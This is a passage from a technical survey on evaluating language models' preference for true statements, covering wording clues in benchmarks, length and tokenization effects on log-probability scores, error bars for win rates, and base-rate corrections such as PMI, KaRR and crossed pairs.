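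Models can also infer a missing question from its answer options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, examined the reasoning that models wrote when answering school science questions without seeing the questions themselves. The models sometimes followed a shallow cue, such as picking the "messiest" number, but they often recalled facts or tried to guess the question. When they guessed a question and then chose correctly, the guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they chose wrongly. Written reasoning may not fully reflect how a model reached its answer, but these models passed several checks of whether it did.

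A classifier meant to find clues in wording should therefore be too simple to store any facts. This matters even more for statements than for answers, because an answer can be shown to the classifier without its question. A model that has learned where Lomé is can reject "The city of Lomé is in France" without using any clue in the wording.

The six features would be nearly useless on that pair, since the two statements differ on only one of them, average word length. A better check for matched pairs is a classifier that sees only which country each statement names, because it would catch any country that appears mostly in true statements or mostly in false ones. Testing it on cities left out of its training keeps memorized pairs from raising its score. A probe trained on the same statements has to be more accurate than a wording-only classifier like this one before its accuracy can count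 as evidence about truth.

### Removing the pairs that carry the clue

Namjoo and colleagues also developed Audit-Prune, a method for removing clues from an existing set. It deletes pairs instead of rewriting them, so nobody has to check new true and false labels. It works as follows:

1. Compute the six features for every answer and divide each by its standard deviation, so that all are on a common scale.
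2. Train the classifier, note the weight it gives each feature, and measure its AUC on held-out pairs.
3. Find the average difference between true and false answers on each feature. In TruthfulQA, true answers have more negations.
4. Score each pair by how strongly it supports these differences, using the formula below.
5. Remove the pair with the highest score, then repeat steps 1 to 4 until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit.
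6. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that can return without taking the AUC above the limit. Repeat until none can.

The score of a pair is

b = Σ |β| × |d|

where β is the classifier's weight for a feature and d is the difference between the pair's true and false answers on it, in standard deviations. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the average.

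Suppose true answers have more negations and more words on average, and the weights are 0.8 for negations and 0.1 for length. In one pair, the true answer has 1.5 standard deviations more negations but is 0.5 standard deviations shorter. The pair scores 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and length adds nothing because the true answer is the shorter one. If the false answer had the extra negations instead, the pair would score zero and would probably stay in the set, where it would help cancel the clue.

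With a limit of 0.53, Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 TruthfulQA pairs, including 89 that it restored in the last step. The AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528 and accuracy from 68.9% to 52.2%, so the clue is barely detectable. This drop depended on recalculating the scores after every removal. When the researchers calculated them only once and removed pairs in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

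Fourteen open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, ranked in a similar order on the cleaned set and the full one. The rank correlation was 0.915, where 1 means the same order. For random selections of 476 pairs, the correlation with the full set averaged 0.961, and it fell below 0.915 in 8% of them. Cleaning therefore changed the ranking a little more than dropping pairs at random usually would.

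The cleaning also changed the mix of topics. The cleaned set still has 78 of the 100 questions about general misconceptions, but only 6 of the 22 about superstitions and 3 of the 16 about nutrition. The correct answer to a question about a superstition is usually that nothing happens, so the method probably removed many questions for which a denial was the right answer.

A low AUC rules out only the clues that the chosen features can capture. Models that see only the answer options do worse on GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of the common-sense test HellaSwag, than on HellaSwag itself. But a classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options reached 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. A classifier that sees only part of the text can also miss clues. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) studied classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another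 or contradicts it. In two of its examples, a classifier that saw only the second sentence was wrong, but one that also saw the last noun of the first sentence was right. In one of these, about a boy smiling at a camera, the noun was "camera".

Rewriting the false answers can introduce a new clue. When Ovcharov rewrote them for the judges' exam, accuracy without the question fell to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The new wrong options were recognizable, so the set still contained a clue, but it now favored the wrong answers.

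### Whether a model relies on the clue

A set of statements can contain a clue that a particular model doesn't use. ChatGPT would have reached 93.3% accuracy on HaluEval by following the length rule, but it scored 62.6%. It had no training on HaluEval's labels, so it was unlikely to treat longer answers as false. A classifier trained on those labels would quickly learn the rule, so clues are a bigger problem for probes than for comparisons of likelihood.

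A model trained on data with clues does not always depend on them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to predict whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. A version given only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, so the data contained strong clues. The researchers edited the first sentence in 300 examples so that the right answer changed while the second sentence stayed the same. The version given both sentences was right between 76% and 90% of the time for five of the six kinds of change, and 42% of the time for the sixth. A simpler model based on short word sequences was right 16% of the time overall.

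Another test uses crossed pairs, which are two questions with the same two options but different correct answers. A model that ignores the question can do no better than guessing on a set of such pairs. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) assembled a set from commonsense questions in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on it as on the original questions, so clues in the options did not seem to be the main reason for any model's rank.

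A set can also reverse a clue so that it points to the wrong answer, whereas crossing only makes the clue useless. On a reversed set, a model that relies on truth should do about as well as before, and one that relies mostly on the clue should fall below 50%. Namjoo and colleagues built such a set, SurfaceFlipped-131, with 131 new pairs about myths. Each false answer opens with a negation, contains a hedge and is longer than the true answer, which is a plain assertion. In the pair on juice cleanses, the true answer is "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets", and the false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice".

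The researchers tested classifiers built on the activations of nine models, trained either on all of TruthfulQA or on the 476 cleaned pairs. They also trained classifiers on random selections of 476 pairs, to check that any difference was not due to having fewer pairs. A second test set, Natural-131, has factual questions with answers that a model wrote, with no attempt made to produce or avoid these clues. The table gives the share of pairs in which each classifier preferred the true answer.

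| Classifier built on | Reversed clues, full training set | Reversed clues, random 476 | Reversed clues, cleaned 476 | Natural, full training set | Natural, cleaned 476 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 34.7% | 45.8% | 64.9% | 60.3% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
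| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% | 53.4% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.8% | 49.2% | 57.3% | 61.1% | 58.8% |
| Six features only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 59.5% | 67.9% |

After training on the full set, the Llama classifier preferred the false answer in almost three quarters of the reversed pairs. Cleaning the training data raised its accuracy by 18 points, but still left it below 50%. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly; the one built on Qwen2.5 1.5B was among those that did not. On the natural questions, cleaning made no significant difference for any classifier. The Llama classifier had evidently learned to use the wording, while some of the others depended on it much less.

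The comparison between the two training sets is more reliable than the comparison between the two test sets, which also differ in topic and difficulty. The reversed false answers can also be awkward, as in "Nobody towered over Napoleon more than his own guards". In early drafts, the added negation often denied the myth, which made the answer meant to be false true. The researchers changed their instructions to the model writing the pairs and checked every pair in the final set against sources.

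A reversed set also has to suit the measure it is used with. In SurfaceFlipped-131, the false answers are 4 to 10 words longer than the true ones. This works against a classifier that learned from TruthfulQA to associate slightly longer answers with truth, but it helps a model scored by total log-probability, which could prefer the true answers only because they are shorter.

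## Turning log-probabilities into a score: length, tokens and uncertainty

The simplest score for a statement is its log-probability, but this favors shorter answers. Researchers usually correct the bias by dividing by length. This correction can also go wrong, and it sometimes determines which answer scores highest.

### Three scores

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, define the scores in common use. For an answer with tokens a₁ to aₘ after a text x, they are:

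- the sum, S = Σ log P(aᵢ | x, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)
- the mean per token, S / m
- the mean per byte, S / B, where B is the answer's length in bytes

A byte is a unit of computer storage. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, so for most English text the mean per byte is the same as the mean per character. The "é" in Lomé takes two bytes.

The sum is the right score if we want to know which answer the model is more likely to write, because it is the logarithm of the probability that the model writes that answer. The mean per token makes sense if the log-probability of an answer normally falls in proportion to its number of tokens, so that a three-token answer has a log-probability one and a half times as negative as a two-token answer. The mean per byte makes sense if the same is true of bytes.

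Here are two pairs with invented log-probabilities. One is about Koudougou, a city in Burkina Faso, and the other is about N'Djamena, the capital of Chad. The byte counts include the space before each name.

| Answer | Tokens | Bytes | Sum | Mean per token | Mean per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso (true) | 3 | 13 | −6.0 | −2.0 | −0.46 |
| Ivory Coast (false) | 2 | 12 | −5.0 | −2.5 | −0.42 |
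| Chad (true) | 1 | 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.40 |
| Papua New Guinea (false) | 3 | 17 | −5.1 | −1.7 | −0.30 |

For Koudougou, the sum favors Ivory Coast, which the model is 2.7 times as likely to write as Burkina Faso. The mean per token favors Burkina Faso, because its log-probability of −6 is divided by three tokens. The mean per byte favors Ivory Coast again, because the two names are almost the same length.

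For N'Djamena, taking the mean causes the error. The model gives "Chad" a probability of 13.5% and "Papua" only 0.7%. But once it has written "Papua", the tokens "New" and "Guinea" are nearly certain, with log-probabilities of −0.05 each. These two tokens raise the average enough that Papua New Guinea scores higher than Chad on both means, although the model is about twenty times less likely to start with "Papua" than with "Chad".

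This can happen to almost any long answer if the prompt lists the options. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, points out that the first few tokens then identify the option and the rest have probabilities near one.

### Which part to score

The statements in a matched pair usually begin with the same words. We can score the whole statement or only the part from the first differing word onwards. This choice doesn't affect the comparison if we sum the log-probabilities, but it can if we take their mean and the answers differ in length.

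Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the shared opening has five tokens and a log-probability of −20. The true answer adds one token at −2, and the false answer adds two tokens at −5 in total. If the mean covers only the answer, the true one scores higher, at −2 against −2.5. If it covers the whole statement, the false one scores higher, at −25/7, or −3.57, against −22/6, or −3.67. This happens because the opening contains an unusual city name, which lowers the average so much that almost any additional token raises it. A mean should therefore cover only the part that differs.

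If the country comes first, as in "Togo contains the city of Lomé", the score can either run from the country to the end or cover only the ending that both statements share. Gu and colleagues score only the shared ending for WinoGrande, a collection of fill-in-the-blank puzzles. The scored words are identical in the two versions, so length can't affect the comparison. For the Lomé pair, this score would measure how strongly each country predicts "contains the city of Lomé" and would leave out the probability of the country's name.

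The scored part should also include the full stop. "Guinea" is the beginning of "Guinea-Bissau", so a model that expects "Guinea-Bissau" will also give "Guinea" a high probability. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) describes the same problem with numbers, where the probability of "1" can include the probability of "12". Its intended rule multiplies the probability of each number by the probability that the next token is not a digit. Scoring the full stop similarly helps separate "Guinea" from "Guinea-Bissau".

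### How tokens affect the score

A mean per token depends on how a model's vocabulary splits the words. Suppose a second model gives Burkina Faso the same total of −6 but splits it into two tokens. The mean per token is then −3, and Ivory Coast scores higher. The two models give both names the same probabilities but get opposite results. Gu and colleagues consider this dependence unimportant because a test only ranks the answers within one model, but it is a problem for anyone comparing models.

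The way a tokenizer handles spaces can also distort word probabilities. Most vocabularies attach the space before a word to the word's first token, so the model doesn't predict the end of a word until it predicts the start of the next. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) illustrates this with "I was a matron in France" and "I was a mat in France". GPT-2 splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron", so "matron" can never get a higher probability than "mat", even though the sentence with "mat" is strange. Part of the penalty for the strange sentence falls on the next word, "in", because the model gives "ron" a high probability after "mat".

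Oh and Schuler also prove that word probabilities calculated this way can add up to more than one. If a model is certain to write "mat" and then certain to write "ron", both "mat" and "matron" get a probability of 1. Their correction counts the space after a word instead of the space before it. It multiplies the word's probability by the probability that the next token begins a new word, and divides by the probability that a new word would begin where this one does. This hardly changes the total for a whole sentence, so it matters mainly when researchers score a single word.

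The prompt shouldn't end with a space either. If it ends with "is in ", the model has to continue with "Togo" without its usual leading space, a token sequence that is rare in training data. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a widely used program for testing models, move such spaces from the prompt to the answer. *Mind the Gap* (2025) measured a related effect on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with lettered options. Every model tested was more accurate when the space and the answer letter formed one token than when they were separate, and the gain was statistically significant for all but two.

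### What the corrections did in practice

Gu and colleagues compared four scores on 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none further trained as chatbots. The scores were the sum of the log-probabilities, their mean per token, their mean per character, and the sum after dividing out the answer's base rate. This table gives the average accuracy on five of their ten collections.

| Collection | Sum | Per token | Per character | Base rate divided out |
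|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.5% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 61.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 33.0% | 44.2% | 42.5% | 54.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 77.0% | 76.5% | 78.7% | 70.0% |
| PIQA | 76.8% | 77.3% | 77.6% | 64.1% |
| BoolQ | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.8% | 70.5% |

No score was best on every benchmark. The mean per character was best for all 15 models on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most natural continuation of a text, and dividing out the base rate was best for all 15 on OpenBookQA. On PIQA, the same division lowered accuracy by almost 13 points. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small models, also found that the mean per character often did better than the mean per token on HellaSwag and PIQA, though not for every training method.

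Correcting for length can raise accuracy on BoolQ for no good reason. The answers, "yes" and "no", are single tokens, so there is no difference in token length to correct. Dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of characters still raised Pythia-1B's accuracy from 56.6% to 61.1%. "Yes" has one more letter than "no", so the division favours "yes".

Gu and colleagues recommend a score for each collection, based partly on which gave the highest accuracy. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, object that accuracy and convention don't show which set-up gives the most informative results. In a test of whether a model prefers the truth, choosing by accuracy also inflates the measured preference, because it selects the score under which true answers win most often. Researchers should choose the score before they see the results,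 or choose it using other statements.

Dividing by length can also lower accuracy. *Evalita-LLM* (Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues, 2025) tested six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on Italian tasks, including one where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. With two of that task's six prompts, the possible answers differed slightly in length, and dividing by length in bytes lowered accuracy in nine of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. One model's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, and another's from 57.5% to 47.5%.

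The accuracy of two other models fell to 45.5%. In this task, "does not follow" was the right answer for 180 of the 400 sentence pairs, so a model that always gave that answer would score 45%. Perhaps the division pushed these models towards one answer on nearly every pair. On questions to public offices, where the answers varied much more in length, the same division helped, raising one model's accuracy from 30.4% to 46.4%.

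The choice between the mean and the sum of log-probabilities can determine whether a model seems to have changed. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) compressed SmolLM2-1.7B by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. They tested both versions on the same 2,000 items from HaluEval, whose false answers are much longer than its true ones. Compression raised accuracy by a statistically significant 9.8 points when answers were scored by mean log-probability, but by only 0.8 points, which was not significant, when they were scored by the sum.

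### When to match lengths instead

When the answers are names, numbers or short phrases, it is better to match their lengths in advance. If the true and false answers have the same number of tokens, the sum and the mean of their token log-probabilities rank them the same way, and the comparison requires no assumption about how length affects probability. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) does this with answers such as "16-bit", giving all the options for a question the same format and number of tokens.

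Matching names by token count restricts the facts a test can cover. A test limited to countries with one-token names will contain mostly well-known countries, and a set matched for several models must exclude every pair whose names differ in token count under any of the models' tokenizers. If this would exclude too many facts, crossed pairs can be used instead, because they cancel any fixed advantage for the longer name.

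Neither method works for full-sentence answers such as those in TruthfulQA, which are hard to match without rewriting them. For these answers, researchers can report both the sum and a mean of the log-probabilities. A preference that appears under only one of them may be an effect of length.

### From pairs to a result

For each pair, let d be the score of the true statement minus the score of the false one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which d is above zero, with ties counting as half. The mean difference is the average of d over all pairs.

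The win rate and the mean difference can lead to opposite conclusions. If d is 0.1 in nine pairs and −5 in the tenth, the win rate is 90% but the mean difference is −0.41. The win rate does not measure how strongly the model prefers each answer, while one extreme pair can dominate the mean. Reporting both, along with the median of d, makes such cases visible.

A win rate also misses gradual change. Qian and colleagues note the same problem with accuracy. The probability of the right answer can rise steadily during training, but accuracy doesn't change until the right answer overtakes the others. They found that this probability was more useful than accuracy for models with 2 billion parameters, and that accuracy became more competitive in larger ones. In one of their examples, six models trained on different Norwegian texts came out in largely the reverse order when the researchers changed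 the measure, the question format, the length correction and the way of averaging. Because all four changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

A win rate needs a margin of error, even though a model's probabilities hardly vary from one run to the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions its makers could have written. For a win rate W over n independent pairs, the standard error is

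SE = √(W(1 − W) / n)

and the 95% interval is W ± 1.96 × SE. With 600 wins in 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 1.5 points and the interval runs from 57% to 63%.

If we test two models on the same pairs, we should compare their results pair by pair. Suppose one model is right on 60% of 1,000 pairs and the other on 63%. If we treat the results as separate samples, the difference of 3 points has a standard error of 2.2 points, so it could easily be due to chance. But suppose the models disagree on only 70 pairs, with the second model right on 50 of them and the first on 20. If they were equally good, we would expect each to be right on about 35, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. This method is McNemar's test, which Abbas and colleagues use to compare a compressed model with the original. It is just as useful for comparing two prompts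 or two ways of scoring.

The bootstrap is another way to find an interval. It draws 1,000 pairs at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, but it is convenient for measures such as the median. Biderman and colleagues point out that such an interval describes only how much the result would vary with other questions of the same kind. It doesn't cover the variation from changing the prompt.

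### Why 1,000 pairs can be worth far fewer

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Pairs made from the same template share its wording, so a model that handles one badly may handle them all badly.

Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 pairs from 20 templates, with 50 pairs from each. In an extreme case, the model prefers the true statement in every pair from 12 of the templates and the false one in every pair from the other 8, so its win rate is 60%. If the pairs were independent, a model with no preference would get at least 600 wins less than once in a billion attempts. But all the pairs from a template give the same result, so there are only 20 independent results, and a model with no preference would win at least 12 of them about a quarter of the time.

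Most cases lie between these extremes. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every two results from the same group:

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

s is the result for a pair, s̄ is the average over all pairs, and the sum is over all combinations of two different pairs from the same template. If results within a template tend to be similar, these products are mostly positive and the error grows.

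When all groups have the same size k and the same correlation ρ between their results, the formula reduces to SE² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ). The 1,000 pairs then contain as much evidence as 1,000 / (1 + 49ρ) independent ones:

| Correlation within a template | Equivalent independent pairs | Standard error | 95% interval for a 60% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.5 points | 57% to 63% |
| 0.05 | 290 | 2.9 points | 54% to 66% |
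| 0.2 | 93 | 5.1 points | 50% to 70% |
| 1 | 20 | 11.0 points | 39% to 81% |

With only 20 groups, even these intervals are slightly too narrow, because the correlation itself is uncertain.

Grouping related questions can greatly increase the standard error in real tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found a standard error of 1.34 for an Anthropic model when treating the questions about each passage as a group, compared with 0.44 when treating all the questions as independent. The 9,622 questions therefore give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, grouping raised the standard error by only 10%.

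A bootstrap can account for grouping by resampling whole templates, each with all its pairs, instead of single pairs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with questions, resampling each one together with all its paraphrases. Crossed pairs should also stay together, since they share their cities and countries. If a set repeats countries across many templates, researchers can resample by country as well as by template and report at least the wider of the two intervals. *evalci* (2026) is a software library for paired and grouped comparisons.

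Adding more pairs to the same templates barely reduces the standard error. With 20 templates and a correlation of 0.2 between pairs that share a template, going from 1,000 pairs to a million reduces it only from 5.1 points to 4.9. Spreading the original 1,000 pairs over 40 templates reduces it to 3.7.

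## Correcting for how common the words and entities are

More pairs and a better margin of error don't help if one answer is simply a more common word than the other. Suppose a model gives these log-probabilities to the country that completes "The city of … is in":

| City | Togo | France |
|---|---|---|
| Lomé | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Lyon | −9.0 | −0.4 |

The model gets Lyon right, but after Lomé it ranks "France" above "Togo" by 0.5. Yet it is about 665 times as likely to write "Togo" after Lomé as after Lyon, so it has evidently learned something that links Lomé to Togo. Comparing the two countries after Lomé doesn't show this, because "France" is much more likely than "Togo" to begin with.

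### Dividing by a neutral prompt

Holtzman and colleagues proposed the best-known correction to address surface form competition, in which different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. One of their questions is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is right but not among the options. This can leave "whirlpool bath", the correct option, with less probability than "puddle".

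Their score, domain conditional PMI (pointwise mutual information), is

PMI = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | stub)

The stub is a short text that calls for the same kind of answer but gives no information about the question. For general questions, Holtzman and colleagues used "? the answer is:", and for "The bar closed because" they used only "because". The score measures how much the question raises the log-probability of the answer above its value after the stub. "Whirlpool bath" is rare after the stub too, so its rarity no longer lowers its score.

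Suppose that after the stub "The city is in", the model gives "Togo" a log-probability of −8.0 and "France" −2.5. Subtracting these from the log-probabilities for Lomé gives "Togo" a score of −2.5 + 8.0 = 5.5 and "France" −2.0 + 2.5 = 0.5, so the correct answer scores higher.

The link with surface form competition comes from a symmetry in the formula. In theory,

log [P(answer | question) / P(answer)] = log [P(question | answer) / P(question)]

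The probability of the question is the same for every option, so PMI ranks the options by how probable each one makes the question. Every option is therefore scored on the same string, and different wordings of an answer no longer compete for probability.

Holtzman and colleagues tested this on COPA, a dataset in which a model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. They reversed the items, comparing the probability of "the bar closed" after each cause instead of the probability of each cause after "The bar closed because". Changing "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30 AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original format, while in the reversed format it stayed at about −12.

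They concluded that competition was the main reason plain probability did badly. Their accuracy figures support this only weakly. Reversing the items raised plain probability's accuracy for four of the eight models, lowered it for three and left it unchanged for one. The largest GPT-3 model scored 85.2% on the original items with plain probability, 83.6% on the reversed ones and 89.2% on the original items with PMI. The reversed sentences were a little less natural, which may have lowered accuracy somewhat. Even so, PMI probably helps largely because it removes each answer's base rate, whether or not the answer has synonyms.

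*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that competition can't change a model's choice when the probability left for all other strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if a model gives "whirlpool bath" 55% and "puddle" 35%, only 10% is left, so "whirlpool bath" would still win even if all of that went to synonyms of "puddle". When the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, competition could have affected no more than 5% of instruction-trained models' answers. In the Lomé example, the two countries together get only 22% of the probability and are 5 points apart, so competition could still change the result.

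### When the correction goes too far

PMI removes everything that makes an answer likely in general, which sometimes includes useful information. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on HellaSwag from 57.6% to 53.5% and on ARC-Easy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many false endings in HellaSwag are strange whatever text comes before them, and that many right answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases; dividing by the base rate removes both clues.

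The division in PMI can lower a weak model's accuracy more than a strong model's, because the weak model's answers depend less on the question. Gu and colleagues found that PMI lowered Pythia-1B's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ from 56.6% to 41.0%, while Llama 3 70B's accuracy rose from 91.2% to 91.7%.

Common answers also have a lower maximum PMI. A log-probability can't rise above zero, so an answer's PMI can't exceed −log P(answer | stub). With the stub "The city is in", "France" can score at most 2.5, even if the model is certain of it, while "Togo" can score up to 8.0. Wiegreffe and colleagues similarly note that an answer that fits many questions gets an artificially low score on each of them.

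How low the ceiling is depends on the stub. Biderman and colleagues list an empty string, a start-of-text marker and "Answer:" as possible choices. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates with no stub varied wildly, since models don't learn to predict fragments of documents out of context. A stub such as "Answer:" has a milder form of this problem, because it gives no hint that the answer should be a country. Suppose the model gives "Togo" −15.0 and "France" −6.0 after "Answer:". The advantage of the right country over the wrong one is then:

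| City | Plain log-probability | PMI with "The city is in" | PMI with "Answer:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lomé (Togo minus France) | −0.5 | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| Lyon (France minus Togo) | 8.6 | 3.1 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

With "Answer:" as the stub, PMI ranks Togo above France as the country Lyon is in, although the model is more than 5,000 times as likely to write "France". Changing the stub moved the error from the other city to Lyon, while the model's responses to both cities stayed the same.

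This stub has given mixed results. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that GPT-3's developers divided by the answer's probability after "Answer:" or "A:" and found an improvement on only 5 of 17 collections. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) still uses "Answer:", but only for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, and corrects for length on most of its other tasks.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found that PMI always improved accuracy when the prompt didn't list the answer options. It generally lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models, which did best when the prompt listed the options. They therefore recommend PMI for models trained only to predict text, when the options aren't listed, and advise against it for instruction-trained models.

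Research on grammar points the same way. A score called SLOR subtracts the log-probability that a sentence would have from the frequencies of its words alone, and divides the result by the sentence's length:

SLOR = (log P(sentence) − log P(words by frequency)) / length

For an earlier generation of models, SLOR matched people's judgments of how natural a sentence sounds better than other scores did. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that a score that corrects only for length works better for later models. Perhaps the probabilities that later models assign to sentences depend less on word frequency, so subtracting it in full overcorrects.

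### KaRR: varying the subject and the relation

PMI uses a single stub to represent all the prompts that lack the relevant information. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, use many prompts and divide in two ways. They treat a fact as a subject s, a relation r and an answer o, such as Lomé, "is in the country" and Togo. Their score, KaRR, combines two ratios:

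- the relation ratio, P(o | s, r) / P(o | s), which compares the prompt with other prompts about Lomé
- the subject ratio, P(o | s, r) / P(o | r), which compares it with prompts about the countries of other cities

KaRR is the square root of the product of the two ratios. Suppose the model gives "Togo" a probability of 0.08 after "The city of Lomé is in", 0.01 on average in other statements about Lomé, and 0.0005 on average when the city varies. Dividing the first probability by each of the other two gives ratios of 8 and 160, so KaRR is about 36. If the corresponding probabilities for "France" are 0.14, 0.035 and 0.05, the ratios are 4 and 2.8, and KaRR is only about 3.3.

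The method also addresses surface form competition by adding up the probabilities of an answer's different names, such as "playwright" and "dramatist", and it averages over several names for the subject and several wordings of the relation. A fact counts as known if its KaRR exceeds 22. Dong and colleagues chose this cutoff so that the share of facts GPT2-XL "knew" would match the share that human raters judged it to know on a sample of 200.

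A test of KaRR on GPT2-XL checked whether common answers could inflate the score. It took the answers the model favored when a template had no subject and inserted them into facts where they were false. KaRR counted 1.9% of these false facts as known, compared with 16.9% of the true ones. A looser method, which accepts any answer among the model's top ten outputs, accepted 64.3% of the false facts and 17.0% of the true ones.

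Averaging the answer's probability over several prompts, without division, can also keep common answers out. With a cutoff of 0.13, this method accepted none of the false facts and 7.5% of the true ones. KaRR's advantage is that it recognized more than twice as many true facts.

The test used false answers that were common in general, so it doesn't show how KaRR handles a false answer linked to a particular subject, as France is to Lomé. The relation ratio should help, since it divides out how often "France" appears in other statements about Lomé. But it also divides out how often "Togo" appears in them, and a true answer usually appears in many statements about its subject.

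### Crossed pairs

Crossed pairs avoid the need to estimate how common an answer is, because each answer is true once and false once. The score is the sum for the two true statements minus the sum for the two false ones:

D = [log P(Togo | Lomé) + log P(France | Lyon)] − [log P(France | Lomé) + log P(Togo | Lyon)]

With the log-probabilities given at the start, D = (−2.5 − 0.4) − (−2.0 − 9.0) = 8.1. The plain comparison failed on Lomé, but the double difference is strongly positive.

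To see what cancels, we can write each log-probability as a sum of four parts:

log P(a | s) = m + u(s) + v(a) + w(s, a)

Here m is an overall average, u(s) is the effect of the subject on every answer, v(a) is the effect of the answer after every subject, and w(s, a) is whatever is particular to the combination. The frequency of the word "France" belongs to v(France), and so does any fixed penalty for the length of its name. Substituting this into D gives +2m − 2m for the average. Each city appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so u(Lomé) and u(Lyon) cancel. Each country does too, so v(Togo) and v(France) cancel. What remains is

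D = w(Lomé, Togo) + w(Lyon, France) − w(Lomé, France) − w(Lyon, Togo)

The same algebra explains the bottom row of the table of stubs. Each stub subtracts one number from every score for "Togo" and another from every score for "France". These numbers depend only on the answer, so they cancel, and D is 8.1 for every stub. We therefore don't need PMI when we can build crossed pairs.

*The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?* (2022) used a similar control to test whether models understand the English construction "the more …, the more …". It swapped two adjectives so that each was the correct answer in one version, and kept the correct answer in the same position. It also swapped the names of the people described, in case a model associated certain names with certain adjectives.

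A positive D shows that the model distinguishes the two cities, but it may have learned about only one of them. Suppose it has learned nothing about Lomé and treats it like any other city, giving "Togo" −8.0 and "France" −2.5. Then D = (−8.0 − 0.4) − (−2.5 − 9.0) = 3.1, all of which comes from what the model has learned about Lyon.

### Comparing contexts instead of answers

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, use a stricter rule. They hold the answer fixed and compare its probability in two contexts, and a model must be right about both answers to get full marks. For the two cities, this means

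log P(Togo | Lomé) > log P(Togo | Lyon), and log P(France | Lyon) > log P(France | Lomé)

The first difference is −2.5 + 9.0 = 6.5 and the second is −0.4 + 2.0 = 1.6. They add up to the same 8.1, but now neither is allowed to be negative. If "France" had scored −2.3 after Lyon, D would still have been positive, at 6.2, even though the model would have been more likely to write "France" after Lomé than after Lyon. The model would have earned half marks under EWoK's rule.

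Each comparison scores the same country name twice, so the name's frequency and length cancel out, but the effect of the city remains. If "Lyon" makes every country name likelier, it helps with "France" and hurts with "Togo", which is why a model has to get both right to pass. Passing still doesn't show that a model has learned about both cities. The model that had learned nothing about Lomé would pass, since −8.0 is above −9.0 and −0.4 is above −2.5. Replacing Lyon with several invented city names would test Lomé more cleanly, because the model can't have learned anything about them.

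EWoK tests everyday knowledge rather than geography. One item has two contexts, "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left" and "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right", and two targets, "The piano is right of Ali" and "The piano is left of Ali". Each target makes sense in only one context. The researchers wrote 880 templates in 11 domains, such as social relations and physical interactions, and filled each with five sets of names and objects to make 4,374 items. A model that ignores the context scores 0.5.

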